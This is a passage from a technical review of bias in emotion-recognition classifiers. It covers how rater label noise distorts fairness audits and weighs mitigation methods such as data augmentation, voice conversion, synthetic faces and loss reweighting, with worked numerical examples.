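This gap can appear even when raters treat both groups the same. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with 200 angry in the first and 100 in the second, and in both groups raters miss 20% of angry people and wrongly mark 4.4% of the others as angry. The share of people labeled angry who are angry, $p$, is 0.82 in the first group and 0.67 in the second, so the model with equal true rates shows an 11-point gap.

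### When the independence assumption fails

A model trained on raters' labels learns some of the cues that misled the raters, so it will tend to misclassify the same people. Suppose the model with equal true rates flags 20 of the 40 men wrongly marked as angry, instead of the two expected if its errors were independent of the raters', and flags 18 fewer of the other men who are not angry. Its true rates stay the same, but its measured TPR for men rises from 0.55 to 0.70 because it repeats the raters' mistakes, which makes it look fairer.

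Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, start from the opposite assumption. They treat the model's output as dependent on the raters' label alone, which suits a model that has learned everything it knows from those labels. If $\epsilon_g$ is the share of angry people in group $g$ whom raters miss, the true TPR is then:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_g = (1-\epsilon_g)\,\mathrm{TPR}^{\text{measured}}_g + \epsilon_g\,\mathrm{FPR}^{\text{measured}}_g$$

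With $\epsilon$ at 0.40 for women and 0.20 for men, this gives the correct values of 0.60 and 0.80 for the copying model. If a model satisfies equalised odds on the raters' labels, its true TPR gap is $|\epsilon_g-\epsilon_h|$ times the difference between its measured TPR and FPR. Real emotion classifiers probably fall between the two assumptions.

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when developers enforce fairness on biased labels. They flipped 30% of women's labels at random in a census dataset and trained a classifier under a constraint of equal true positive rates. Accuracy for men, whose labels they had left alone, fell from 80.4% to 73.0%.

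An auditor who knows how often the raters err can try to reverse the distortion. Let $q$ be the share of clips not marked angry that are angry by the reference label. Under the independence assumption:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \frac{(1-q)\,\mathrm{TPR}^{\text{measured}} - (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}^{\text{measured}}}{p-q}$$

For the model with equal true rates, $q$ is 20/880 among men, and the formula correctly gives 0.80. For the copying model, the formula gives 1.52 for men, which is impossible, so the auditor can tell that the assumption has failed. It also gives 1.00 for women, which is possible but far from the true 0.60.

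Without an assumption about which people the raters misjudge, the data give only a range for a model's true error rates. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive such ranges for criminal risk scores, where rearrest stands in for reoffending. The simplest version of their result covers labels with false negatives but no false positives, like those for the women in the example. The model flags 48 of the 60 women whom raters marked, and it may flag anywhere from none to all of the 40 whom they missed. Its true TPR for women could therefore be between 0.48 and 0.88, a range wider than most of the gaps that audits report.

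### Do raters judge groups differently?

The evidence on speech is mixed. In *Detecting gender differences in perception of emotion in crowdsourced data*, Memon, Dhamyal and colleagues (2019) had 3,343 online raters judge 17,600 clips from podcasts and television news. Raters adjusted a cartoon face until it matched the emotion they heard, and its position gave scores for valence (how positive the emotion is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems). In a comparison of one man's and one woman's rating of each clip, women gave higher scores on all three. But neither men nor women rated male and female speakers significantly differently.

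This is mildly reassuring, because a shift that applies equally to all speakers should contribute less to a gap between them. But only 2,251 of the clips had a female speaker, against 13,100 with a male speaker, and the men and women said different things. In the recordings that Licht analysed, where the words and the acted emotion were the same, raters scored women's arousal higher.

The mix of raters can also decide the label. *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness* (Chien and Lee, 2024) compares each clip's final label with the most common vote among male raters and among female raters. On IEMOCAP's angry clips, the men's vote matched the label 90.8% of the time and the women's 50.8%. On the Mandarin BIIC-Podcast the gap for anger was smaller, 86.6% against 73.2%, and on happy clips the women's vote matched more often. A high score on IEMOCAP anger therefore mostly reflects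 agreement with the male raters, of whom there were only two.

### Changing the raters can change the verdict

Gómez-Zaragozá, del Amor and colleagues (2024) collected 999 voice messages for *EMOVOME* that 100 Spanish speakers had sent on WhatsApp. Three non-experts rated every message, and two clinical psychologists each rated half. The researchers trained classifiers to predict three levels of valence and three of arousal, using the experts' labels, the non-experts' labels or both combined. They tested each classifier on the same kind of label it was trained on and compared accuracy for men and women.

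| Labels | Valence gap (points) | Arousal gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | About 10, in men's favour | About 10, in men's favour |
| Non-expert | 4.6, in men's favour | 1.9, in women's favour |
| Combined | 0.3 | 1.4 |

An auditor using only the expert labels would report a serious gender gap, while one using the combined labels would report almost none. But the comparison changes both the model and the test labels, so it can't show which caused the difference. The test set is also small, with 20 speakers and about 200 messages. At an accuracy of around 60%, a gap between 100 men's and 100 women's messages has a standard error of about 7 points, even if messages from the same speaker are independent, so the differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

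The evidence on dialect is stronger. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied Los Angeles tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar, such as "be" for habitual actions. They scored each tweet for its density of AAVE features and sampled 875, about half with high density. They used labels from all twelve raters except on the high-density tweets, where they used only those from three African American raters who speak the dialect.

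SpanEmo, a widely used text classifier, had an FPR for anger of 25% on the low-density tweets and 60% on the high-density ones. The researchers counted an emotion as present when SpanEmo's score reached 0.05, a low threshold that helps explain why both rates are so high. GPT-4o-mini, which named emotions directly without a threshold, still had an FPR for anger 2.8 times as high on AAVE, where it also missed joy four times as often.

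Raters who did not speak AAVE saw more disgust in the AAVE tweets than raters who did, and profanity influenced their ratings more. The outputs of the four best models generally matched the non-speakers' ratings more closely than the speakers', except for love. This is roughly the situation of the copying model. If developers tested such a classifier only on non-speakers' labels, much of its bias could go undetected.

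Different people labeled the two sets of tweets. The AAVE tweets had one or two raters each, and the others had 3.4 on average. Part of the gap in false positive rate could reflect the difference in raters, though it would be surprising if that explained a jump from 25% to 60%. Scoring the classifier's predictions on the AAVE tweets against labels from both sets of raters would separate the effect of the raters from that of the classifier.

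### Scoring against each group of raters

That check extends to a table with one row per group of speakers and one column per group of raters. If a model's TPR gap between men and women is 15 points when measured against male raters' labels and 14 against female raters' labels, the choice of raters hardly matters. If the gaps are 15 and −5, the two groups of raters disagree about what the labels should be, and a single figure would hide that. A developer may still have good reason to prefer one column. For example, AAVE speakers' judgments seem the better test for a service that reads AAVE messages.

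Raters from the writer's own group are not always right either. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared third parties' labels with those that writers gave their own posts. For broad emotion categories, raters who were demographically similar to the writer had a median recall of 1.00, against 0.50 for dissimilar raters, but the median F1 score was 0.67 for both. The similar raters caught more of the emotions that writers reported, and probably also labeled more that writers had not reported.

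This approach needs a record of who rated what, and enough raters in each group that a few unusual people don't decide the result. It also gives the developer several gaps to reduce, which may need different corrections. Chien and Lee report in *Tutorial on Understanding and Mitigating Bias in Emotion Recognition Systems* that training a model for parity between male and female speakers substantially widened the disparity by raters' gender, and vice versa.

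### Gaps on distributional labels

With distributional labels, an auditor can measure how far the model's probabilities $p_k$ are from the raters' shares $y_k$, for example with the total variation distance:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \lvert p_k - y_k \rvert$$

Suppose six raters heard a clip as anger, three as disgust and one as neutral. A model that gives anger 0.7, disgust 0.2 and neutral 0.1 is at a distance of 0.1 from the raters' distribution. A model that is certain of anger is at a distance of 0.4, although both models predict the majority label. The group disparity is the difference in average distance between groups.

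This measure suits datasets with many raters per item, such as RAF-DB and CREMA-D, but is useless for the AffectNet images that have only one. It can also produce a false gap between groups when one group's items have fewer raters. Suppose people would split evenly between anger and disgust on every clip, and the model correctly gives each a probability of 0.5. The average distance is about 0.12 with ten raters per clip and 0.25 with three, because small samples are noisier. An auditor can avoid this by drawing the same number of votes for every item. Distributional labels do not correct a bias that most raters have in common, because the vote shares contain it too.

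### Error relative to human agreement

Raters may agree less about some groups, perhaps because the recordings are worse or the expressions more ambiguous. One response is to compare the model's agreement with raters to the raters' agreement with each other. Cohen's kappa is the usual measure. If two raters agree on a share $P_o$ of items and would agree on $P_e$ by chance, then:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

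Suppose raters agree with each other at a kappa of 0.70 on men's clips and 0.50 on women's, and the model agrees with them at 0.56 and 0.40. The model's raw gap between the groups is 0.16, but in both groups it reaches 80% of the human level. Dividing by human agreement is sensible when the women's clips really are harder to judge. Low agreement between raters can also be a sign that the task is too vague for a fairness comparison to mean much. In EMOVOME, kappa between raters was 0.61 to 0.75 for valence but only 0.08 to 0.41 for arousal.

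Raters may disagree because they know little about the group they are judging. Dorn and colleagues found an average kappa for anger of 0.71 among AAVE speakers and 0.50 among the other raters. Using 0.50 as the human level would hold the model to a lower standard because the wrong people did the rating. High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels either, since raters who share a stereotype will agree with each other. I would report a score adjusted for human agreement only beside the raw score.

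### Individual consistency

Group averages can also hide large differences between people. A consistency score tests whether a model gives similar items similar outputs. For each of $N$ items, it compares the output $\hat{y}_i$, which is 1 if the model flags the emotion and 0 if not, with the average output for the $k$ items nearest to it in the encoder's embedding space:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lvert \hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in \mathcal{N}_k(i)}\hat{y}_j \right\rvert$$

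Chien and Lee compare each clip with its 20 nearest neighbours. If the model flags a clip as angry and also flags 15 of those neighbours, the clip adds 0.25 to the sum of disagreements. When they removed gender information from a model to narrow the gap between groups, consistency fell by less than 4% on IEMOCAP but by up to about 20% on BIIC-Podcast, which has many more raters. *Only Subsets Matters*, from the same laboratory, proposes a two-stage method that aims to improve both group fairness and consistency.

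Consistency needs no emotion labels, so rater bias does not distort the score directly. But a model that flags nobody scores a perfect 1, and a model that flags every man and no woman can too, if the embedding places women's voices near other women's and men's near other men's. The score is therefore useful alongside the group gaps but is a poor substitute for them.

A simpler check is to compute accuracy for each speaker and look at the worst ones. *Enrolment-based personalisation for improving individual-level fairness in speech emotion recognition* (2024) criticises standard evaluation for ignoring how well models work for different speakers. Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues cite earlier work in which largely the same speakers were easy or hard for different pretrained models. Checking accuracy this way requires many clips per speaker, and any bias in the labels carries over into the results.

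### Reference labels

Only a reference label can directly expose a bias that all the raters share. For an application that claims to detect what people feel, such as mood monitoring, the natural reference is the person's own report, which often differs from what outsiders see. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared participants' labels of their own emotions in customer-service chats with outside raters' labels. Of all the messages that participants labelled as annoyance or outsiders labelled as neutral, 11.7% received both labels.

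People reporting their own emotions may misremember them, lack words for them or decline to admit them. If men report anger less readily than women, a model that detects anger equally well in both will seem to make more false alerts on men. A person may also feel annoyed without showing it, and no model could detect that from the message. There is a separate dispute over whether expressions reveal feelings at all.

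For faces, an auditor can use action units, which record facial movements. Khan and Stinson used them to find smiling faces with negative outputs, and Chen and Joo used them to audit face labels. Action units suit the narrower question of whether people who make the same expression get the same label. A polite smile and a happy one can look identical, and the rule that turns movements into an emotion is itself a convention. Trained coders are expensive, and software that detects action units may be less accurate for some groups. Voices and text have no equivalent standard reference.

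Cost usually limits reference labels to a small sample. If an auditor randomly chooses 500 clips per group and a tenth are angry, each group has 50 angry clips. At a TPR of 0.80, the standard error of the gap is about 8 points. With this sample, the auditor can detect a gap as large as the false one in the opening example, but not one of 5 points. The auditor can add clips that raters or the model marked angry, provided the calculation weights each clip by the inverse of its probability of being sampled.

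## Data augmentation

Data augmentation adds altered or artificial items to a training set and leaves the test set unchanged. A developer might rotate a photograph, change the voice in a recording or generate a new face, then label the result with an emotion. Augmentation works with any network, and some versions need no group labels. It narrows a group disparity only if the new items supply something the original set lacked, such as more people from an underrepresented group or more examples of a group showing a particular emotion.

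### Ordinary transformations

The simplest method makes altered copies of each photograph by cropping it slightly differently, flipping it, rotating it by a few degrees or changing its brightness. For speech, the equivalent is adding background noise or changing the speed. Each copy keeps the original's label, so the network learns that these changes do not affect the emotion.

Augmentation helps with rare emotions. RAF-DB's training set has 4,772 happy faces and 281 fearful ones. In *On Applicability of Synthetic Datasets for Facial Expression Recognition*, Azmoudeh, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2026) built a version with 10,000 transformed images per emotion, or about 36 for each fearful photograph. Training a network on this version raised the share of fearful faces it detected in AffectNet, a dataset it had not trained on, from 9% to 17%. Augmentation does less to reduce group disparities.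 In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (Xu and colleagues, 2020), it raised accuracy for almost every emotion but on its own left the bias between groups in place.

Suppose a dataset has photographs of 20 people over 70, and a developer makes 50 versions of each. All 50 show the same person with the same wrinkles, expression and label. Let $m$ be the number of original photographs, $c$ the number of versions of each, and $\rho$ the correlation between versions of one photograph in the features that matter for the task. The enlarged set is then worth this many independent photographs:

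$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mc}{1+(c-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation $\rho$ between versions of the same face is 0.9, the 1,000 images are equivalent to about 22 independent ones, and adding more versions barely increases that number. The versions differ in angle and lighting, which the network can learn from younger faces, but it lacks images of a range of older people showing each emotion.

Copying makes each of these 20 people count 50 times in the average loss, so the network has to fit them, but it may do so by memorising them. Copying examples of a rare combination, such as angry women, also gives them more weight and so weakens the link between gender and anger, but the network may memorise these examples too.

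### Stronger transformations for older faces

One response is to transform the scarce group's images more heavily, so that the copies differ more from each other. In *Mitigating Aging Bias in Facial Expression Recognition through Subgroup-Aware Data Augmentation*, Gao, Fu and colleagues (2026) proposed this for people aged 65 and over. Younger faces received flips, crops and mild brightness changes. Older faces received rotations of up to 25 degrees, blur, extra contrast around the eyes and mouth, and elastic deformation, which stretches parts of the image to imitate differences in facial muscles. Elastic deformation seems risky because it could move the lip corners, and raised lip corners are much of what distinguishes a happy face.

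Their best evidence comes from an earlier experiment without the stronger transformations. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of two subsets of AffectNet. One had 15,000 images in AffectNet's original age proportions, with people aged 65–84 in 6% of them and people aged 85 or over in 0.3%. The other had 3,000 images from each of the four younger age bands and all 973 available images of people aged 85 or over. They used five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the data after training on the other four fifths.

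| Age | Accuracy, original proportions (%) | Accuracy, balanced ages (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | 67.7 | 66.3 | −1.4 |
| 18–39 | 69.0 | 68.2 | −0.8 |
| 40–64 | 67.4 | 67.1 | −0.3 |
| 65–84 | 61.5 | 63.0 | +1.5 |
| 85 and over | 64.9 | 69.3 | +4.4 |

The gains for older people came from adding real photographs of them, with only random flips as augmentation. These gains are uncertain. The subset with the original proportions contains about 45 people aged 85 or over, or nine per test fold, so the standard error is about 7 points, larger than the 4.4-point gain for this group. The 1.5-point gain for people aged 65–84 is no larger than its standard error.

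With balanced ages, accuracy for people aged 85 and over also varied less between folds. Its standard deviation fell from 14.0 points to 2.5, which Gao and colleagues read as a sign of more stable learning. However, the larger test sets alone would explain the drop. Accuracy varies by about 16 points from fold to fold when measured on nine images, and by about 3 when measured on 195, the number per fold in the balanced subset.

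The later experiment used the stronger transformations, but it cannot show whether they worked because the two models also differed in training data, optimiser, learning rates and batch size. The comparison model was trained on RAF-DB, and the new one on AffectNet and ExpW images balanced by age and emotion. The comparison model labelled most faces neutral and missed nearly all negative emotions, while the new one detected 65% of sad faces. Balancing the emotions alone could account for that difference. The paper reports substantial gains for older groups, but its test set had very few images of people over 64, all of them showing happiness or sadness.

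### Errors in estimated ages

Any method aimed at older faces requires identifying them first, usually by estimating ages with software. Gao and colleagues began with DeepFace, the program that Hosseini and colleagues used in their audit. DeepFace learned to estimate age from celebrity photographs. Its average error was 10.9 years on UTKFace, which covers ages 0 to 116, compared with a reported 4.65 years on celebrities.

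| True age | DeepFace's average error (years) |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | 22.2 |
| 20–29 | 4.5 |
| 30–39 | 4.3 |
| 70–79 | 27.0 |
| 90–99 | 40.2 |

When DeepFace misjudges an older person's age, it almost always guesses too low, and it typically puts people in their seventies in their late forties. This casts doubt on the finding that about 98% of the faces in the four pooled datasets are aged 16 to 53. Some of those people are probably much older, and that audit may have found small age gaps partly because it counted older faces as middle-aged.

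Gao and colleagues retrained an age estimator on UTKFace with at most 200 images per year of age. Its average error was 7.0 years overall and below 10 years for every decade up to the eighties, but 16.4 years for people in their nineties. Even a modest error rate can misplace enough people to distort a very small group. Suppose 1,000 faces include three people aged 85 or over and 60 aged 65–84. If the estimator moves 5% of the 60 into the oldest band, half the faces in that band are there by mistake. A developer who makes extra copies of faces in that band then copies the misplaced ones too, and an audit using the same estimates includes them when it measures accuracy for the oldest group.

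### Counterfactual copies

Training on counterfactuals, which are copies of examples with the group changed, can remove a correlation between a group and an emotion. Suppose a training set has 240 angry clips of men and 12 of women. If the developer adds a copy of every clip with the voice converted to the other gender and the emotion label unchanged, the set has 252 angry clips for each gender, and gender no longer predicts anger in it. The copies also add examples of a scarce group, although the expressions in them come from people in other groups.

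Text is the easiest data to augment. A program changes "she slammed the door" to "he slammed the door", swaps first names and copies the label to the new sentence. The swaps need some care, because "her" can become "him" or "his" and some sentences, such as those about pregnancy, stop making sense. A word list cannot turn Standard English into AAVE, so this method does little to reduce the false anger alerts that Dorn and colleagues found.

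Face editing needs an image generator. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) gives the generator the same instruction for every photograph and varies only the target race and gender. The generator is told to preserve the expression, approximate age, pose, clothing and background. The paper uses the edited copies for testing, but they could also be used for training.

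The features that signal race or age overlap with those that signal emotion. *From Deception to Perception* (2025) edits photographs of people in pain. It changes only skin tone, because altering other features to change a face's apparent race may also change how intense the pain looks. This preserves the expression but produces a weaker counterfactual, because a classifier may also respond to facial structure, which stays the same.

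For speech, voice conversion software replaces the speaker's voice and keeps the words. Whether the result is a counterfactual depends on the attribute, because ordinary voice conversion keeps the source speaker's accent, as Lin and colleagues point out in their survey. Zhang and colleagues converted non-native Dutch speech to new voices, which added speakers to a scarce accent group but produced no counterfactuals for accent. Such conversion can help with scarcity, but it cannot remove a correlation between accent and label.

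### CO-VADA

*CO-VADA*, by Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), uses voice conversion without group labels. It estimates which clips follow the dataset's dominant patterns from how easily a network learns each clip.

The method first trains a temporary classifier, stopping once its macro-F1 passes 0.5 (0.3 on the harder MSP-Podcast), on the assumption that networks learn shortcuts first, such as "a man's voice suggests anger". Within each emotion, it ranks the clips by their cross-entropy loss under this classifier. The half with the lowest loss are easy clips, which presumably fit the shortcut, and the other half are hard clips. The method then pairs easy clips with hard ones at random, making as many pairs as the emotion has clips. It converts the easy clip in each pair into the hard clip's voice and keeps the easy clip's label. Finally, it trains a new classifier on the original and converted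 clips.

To test the method, Tsai and colleagues removed clips from the training data until one gender had about 20 times as many as the other for each emotion. One training fold of CREMA-D then had 240 angry clips of men and 12 of women, but 102 happy clips of women and 5 of men. They did not change the test data. The table separates the effects of the method's two parts. For "selection only", they gave the hard clips more weight in training but did not convert any.

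| Version | Macro-F1 | TPR gap (gender) | DP gap (gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.651 | 0.278 | 0.103 |
| Selection only | 0.659 | 0.259 | 0.097 |
| Conversion of random pairs | 0.652 | 0.240 | 0.088 |
| Both (CO-VADA) | 0.653 | 0.233 | 0.082 |

The full method reduced the TPR gap by 0.045 and left macro-F1 essentially unchanged. Random conversion alone reduced the gap by 0.038. The remaining 0.007 is too small to attribute to selection, because the TPR gap varied between 0.231 and 0.245 depending on the temporary classifier's stopping point.

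The sorting cannot do much to balance the voices when the skew is this severe. Even if all 12 angry women fall in the hard half, they supply only 12 of its 126 voices. About 24 of the 252 converted clips would then have a woman's voice, and the ratio of men's to women's angry clips would fall only from 20:1 to 13:1. If the random pairs also came from within one emotion, random conversion would leave the ratio at about 20:1, so its benefit would have to come from something else. Perhaps the network relies less on the voice itself because it receives the same sentence in several voices.

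About 84% of the baseline gap remains, and the improvement is uneven. The TPR gap fell by about 0.05 for fear, neutral and disgust. For anger it fell only from 0.277 to 0.270, and the DP gap rose from 0.097 to 0.104. On MSP-Podcast, CO-VADA had the lowest TPR gap of the methods tested, but on MSP-IMPROV, another set of acted speech, a method that clusters speakers by voice did better on both fairness and macro-F1. Because the researchers created the skew by hand, the experiments show little about milder, natural imbalances.

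### When conversion changes the emotion

Pitch, loudness and rhythm carry information about both who is speaking and what they seem to feel, so changing one kind of information can damage the other. The clearest evidence comes from voice anonymisation, which hides a speaker's identity by replacing the voice. The organisers of the contest described in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) first required systems to preserve emotion in 2024 and acknowledge that this makes the task harder.

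In *Why disentanglement-based speaker anonymization systems fail at preserving emotions?*, Gaznepoglu and Peters (2025) ran an emotion classifier on IEMOCAP clips before and after anonymisation. Its average recall over four emotions was 71% on the originals and between 38% and 45% on the anonymised clips, depending on which of four systems was used. In the system they studied most closely, recall for sadness fell from 73% to 3%, and the classifier labelled 49% of sad clips angry. They attribute this partly to artefacts that make speech sound acoustically like angry speech. They also built a version that kept more of the emotion, with an average recall of 65%, but speakers were almost as easy to identify from its output as from the originals.

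Part of this loss may come from the classifier, which was trained only on natural speech and may misjudge artefacts that a listener would ignore. The experiments also do not cover FreeVC, the converter in *CO-VADA*'s main results, where the stable macro-F1 suggests that any damage was tolerable. Still, if a converter makes sad clips sound angry and the developer keeps the label "sad", adding those clips trains the classifier to confuse the two emotions. If the developer converts only angry clips into women's voices, the classifier can also learn to treat the artefacts as a sign of anger in women. Developers can guard against these problems by having people label a sample of converted clips without seeing the original labels, and by converting some clips in every combination of gender and emotion.

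### Mixing items

Mixing creates a new training item by averaging two existing ones. For items $i$ and $j$ with features $x_i$ and $x_j$ and a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_k = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$$

To break a link between gender and anger, a developer can mix a recording of an angry man with one of an angry woman. The new recording has an intermediate voice and the label "angry", so the classifier trains on anger across a range of voices. Mixing examples from two people in the same underrepresented group gives that group more items. But every new item lies between two people already in the data, so mixing cannot supply a kind of older face or voice that the dataset lacks.

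*It's not Fair!*, a 2023 conference paper by Cheong, Spitale and Gunes, describes an early test in affective computing of the version that mixes data from people in the same group. The data were 41 usable recordings of 11 people in weekly coaching sessions, labelled high or low based on the participants' own reports of positive feeling. The researchers mixed facial, voice and text features, with a separate $\lambda$ for each, until the groups had equal numbers of items. They compared this with random oversampling, which repeats existing items.

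In the six classifiers that combined face, voice and text, balancing the data reduced the average accuracy gap between men and women but not the average gap by race. The gender gap was 0.20 without balancing, 0.17 with oversampling and 0.09 with mixing. The race gap was about 0.17 both without balancing and with oversampling, but 0.22 with mixing.

All of these figures come from very few people. The study had 12 recordings of non-white participants, so accuracy for that group should be a multiple of 1/12, but after balancing it takes values such as 0.38 and 0.72. Repeated and mixed items therefore probably entered the test data, where they would resemble items the classifiers had trained on. Cheong and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and a call for bias analysis on small datasets, and it is more useful for that than as evidence for mixing.

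### Generating new faces

Image generators can in principle add new people to a dataset, which transformations cannot do. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image matching a text prompt appears. In 2024, *Improvement in Facial Emotion Recognition using Synthetic Data Generated by Diffusion Model* added synthetic images of the emotions that are rare in RAF-DB, using prompts such as one for a woman in her thirties expressing disgust.

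Azmoudeh and colleagues did this more systematically. Their prompts crossed seven emotions with two genders, five age bands, five racial groups and five head positions, and Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produced about 45,000 usable faces. They compared these faces with several other sources, including GANmut, which edits the expression on photographs of real people, and EmoNet-Face, an existing set of generated faces, which they relabelled with a "teacher" network trained on AffectNet.

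| Training data | RAF-DB accuracy (%) | FER2013 accuracy (%) | AffectNet accuracy (%) | Fear detected on AffectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB alone | 89.6 | 50.8 | 40.2 | 9.0 |
| Transformed RAF-DB images, 10,000 per emotion | 90.7 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 16.9 |
| RAF-DB and Stable Diffusion faces | 88.3 | 54.4 | 43.5 | 10.6 |
| RAF-DB and edited real faces | 89.1 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 34.1 |
| RAF-DB and EmoNet-Face with teacher's labels | 89.1 | 53.3 | 54.9 | 41.4 |

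Ordinary transformations beat the demographically balanced, diffusion-generated faces on all three test sets. The researchers conclude that generated data outperforms ordinary augmentation, but in their tests it did so only on AffectNet, and some of that advantage may come from a teacher model that had learned AffectNet's labels. Their main results give accuracy by emotion, not by demographic group, so it is unknown whether naming ages and races in the prompts made the classifier fairer. Editing the expressions of real people looks more promising for improving fairness, because a developer could start with photographs of older people and create the missing emotions.

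Evidence from other tasks is somewhat more favourable. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained networks first on group-balanced generated images and then on real ones. This worked about as well as Group-DRO, which trains on the worst-off group's errors, and better when the data were severely biased. But those benchmarks did not involve emotions, where a small error in a generated mouth can change the label.

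A face generated from a prompt for fear may not look fearful. *SynFER* (2024) adds action units to the prompt to control the expression and uses a second model to correct the labels. *MAUGen* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) generates each face together with its action-unit labels. These labels give developers something to check other than an onlooker's impression, but the check is only as good as the generator's control of the facial muscles.

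### Stereotypes in the generator

The emotion named in a prompt also affects the gender, race and age of the faces that image generators produce. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used eight generators to create 56,000 portraits of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person, or simply a person, and estimated gender, race and age with software. Without an emotion in the prompt, 80.3% of the faces were aged 20–39 and 7.5% were 40–59. With "angry" in the prompt, the shares were 40.4% and 53.8%. With "disgusted", the share of white faces rose from 49.0% to 81.4%, and the share of Asian faces fell from 26.3% to 2.1%. All four negative emotions increased the share of men.

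A developer who uses plain prompts to make up a shortage of angry faces would therefore add mostly men, many of them middle-aged. Men already account for most of the anger labels in the pooled face datasets, so the augmentation would balance the emotions but strengthen the link between gender and anger. People over 60 were almost absent from the neutral portraits, and four of the eight generators produced no young Black women.

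The developer can balance the number of images per group by naming the group in the prompt, as Azmoudeh and colleagues did, but variety within each group is harder to control. *SynthFaces* (2026), which presents a large generated dataset balanced by age, race and gender, warns that groups scarce in the generator's training data may come out less realistic or less varied. *SynPAIN* (2025), which generated pain expressions partly to make up for scarce data on older adults, found near-duplicate identities at rates of up to 5.7% in some groups, more often among women. With near-duplicates, as with the rotated copies, 1,000 images of similar-looking older people may contain far less information than their number suggests.

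### Copied labels

Almost every method so far copies the label from an original item, including any mistake in it. In the earlier example with reference labels, raters gave the label "angry" to 60 of 100 angry women, 80 of 100 angry men and 40 men who were not angry. Making ten transformed copies of each clip does not change these proportions. If the developer balances the data by converting the 120 men's clips labeled angry into women's voices, a third of the new clips are mislabeled.

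Full counterfactual swapping does better. If the developer converts every clip to the other gender, each kind of voice has 200 angry clips, 140 of them labeled angry, and 1,800 other clips, 40 of them labeled angry. The labels now have the same error rates for both voices, with 30% of angry clips missed and 2.2% of the others wrongly marked, so a classifier can no longer use the voice to learn different standards for women and men. It still learns the raters' average standard. Measured against the raters' original labels, it may look less fair than a classifier that copies their bias, which is a reason to check it on a sample with reference labels.

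Labels from a teacher network carry the same risk. Azmoudeh and colleagues' teacher agreed with the labels on 66.4% of AffectNet's validation images, and they kept any generated face for which it gave one emotion a probability of at least 0.3. If the teacher misses anger in women, it will leave angry women out of the new anger examples, even if the generator has balanced the faces evenly.

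## Reweighting, resampling and worst-group training

A developer who has no good new clips to add can change how much the existing ones count. The clips and their labels stay the same, but the training loss gives more weight to clips of angry women, for example, or to whichever group the network currently performs worst on.

Lin and colleagues deliberately skewed the CREMA-D data, and the extreme imbalance makes it a good worked example. One training fold has 1,776 clips, 357 of women and 1,419 of men. Only 12 of the women's clips are angry, compared with 240 of the men's.

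### Weights for the angry clips

A weighted version of the baseline's average loss multiplies the loss $\ell_i$ of each clip by a weight $w_i$ first:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$$

The weight is usually the frequency that the developer wants divided by the frequency in the data. To remove a link between gender $g$ and emotion $y$, the developer wants the frequency that each combination would have if the two were independent:

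$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

Women make up 20.1% of the clips and anger 14.2%, so if gender and anger were independent, there would be about 51 clips of angry women. There are 12, so each gets a weight of 4.2. By the same calculation, each clip of an angry man gets 0.84. Anger then accounts for 14.2% of the total weight in each gender, so gender no longer predicts anger in the weighted data. Clips of women still account for only about a fifth of the total weight in the loss.

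Lin and colleagues go further with inverse-frequency weights, $n_c/n_{c,g}$, where $n_c$ is the number of clips with emotion $c$ and $n_{c,g}$ is the number of those from group $g$. With 12 angry clips from women and 240 from men, each woman's clip gets a weight of 252/12 = 21 and each man's gets 252/240 = 1.05, so the two groups have equal total weight.

*Bridging the gap in FER* (Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025), a study of age bias in face classifiers, weights each image by $N_{\min}/N_{s,a}$, where $N_{s,a}$ is the number of images with expression $s$ in age group $a$ and $N_{\min}$ is the smallest such number. This formula balances the emotions as well as the groups. In the CREMA-D fold, the smallest combination is sad men, with two clips, so each would weigh 540 times as much as one of the 1,080 clips of neutral men.

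| Weighting | Angry woman's clip | Angry man's clip | Women's share of the weight on anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1 | 1 | 4.8% |
| $P(g)P(y)/P(g,y)$ | 4.2 | 0.84 | 20.1% |
| $n_c/n_{c,g}$ | 21 | 1.05 | 50% |
| $N_{\min}/N$ | 0.17 | 0.008 | 50% |

### Overfitting to twelve clips

With inverse-frequency weights, each of the 12 clips of angry women gets about 4% of the weight on anger, as much as 20 clips of angry men. If raters mislabelled one, that mistake counts 20 times. The clips also come from at most 12 women, so the network can reduce the loss by learning those speakers' voices or the sentences they say. This is overfitting, because those details do not help it recognise anger in other women.

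A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted clips that would be about as informative as a weighted set:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The 252 angry clips have an effective sample size of about 166 under the independence weights and about 46 under the inverse-frequency weights. The developer accepts a noisier estimate of what anger sounds like so that it depends less on male speakers.

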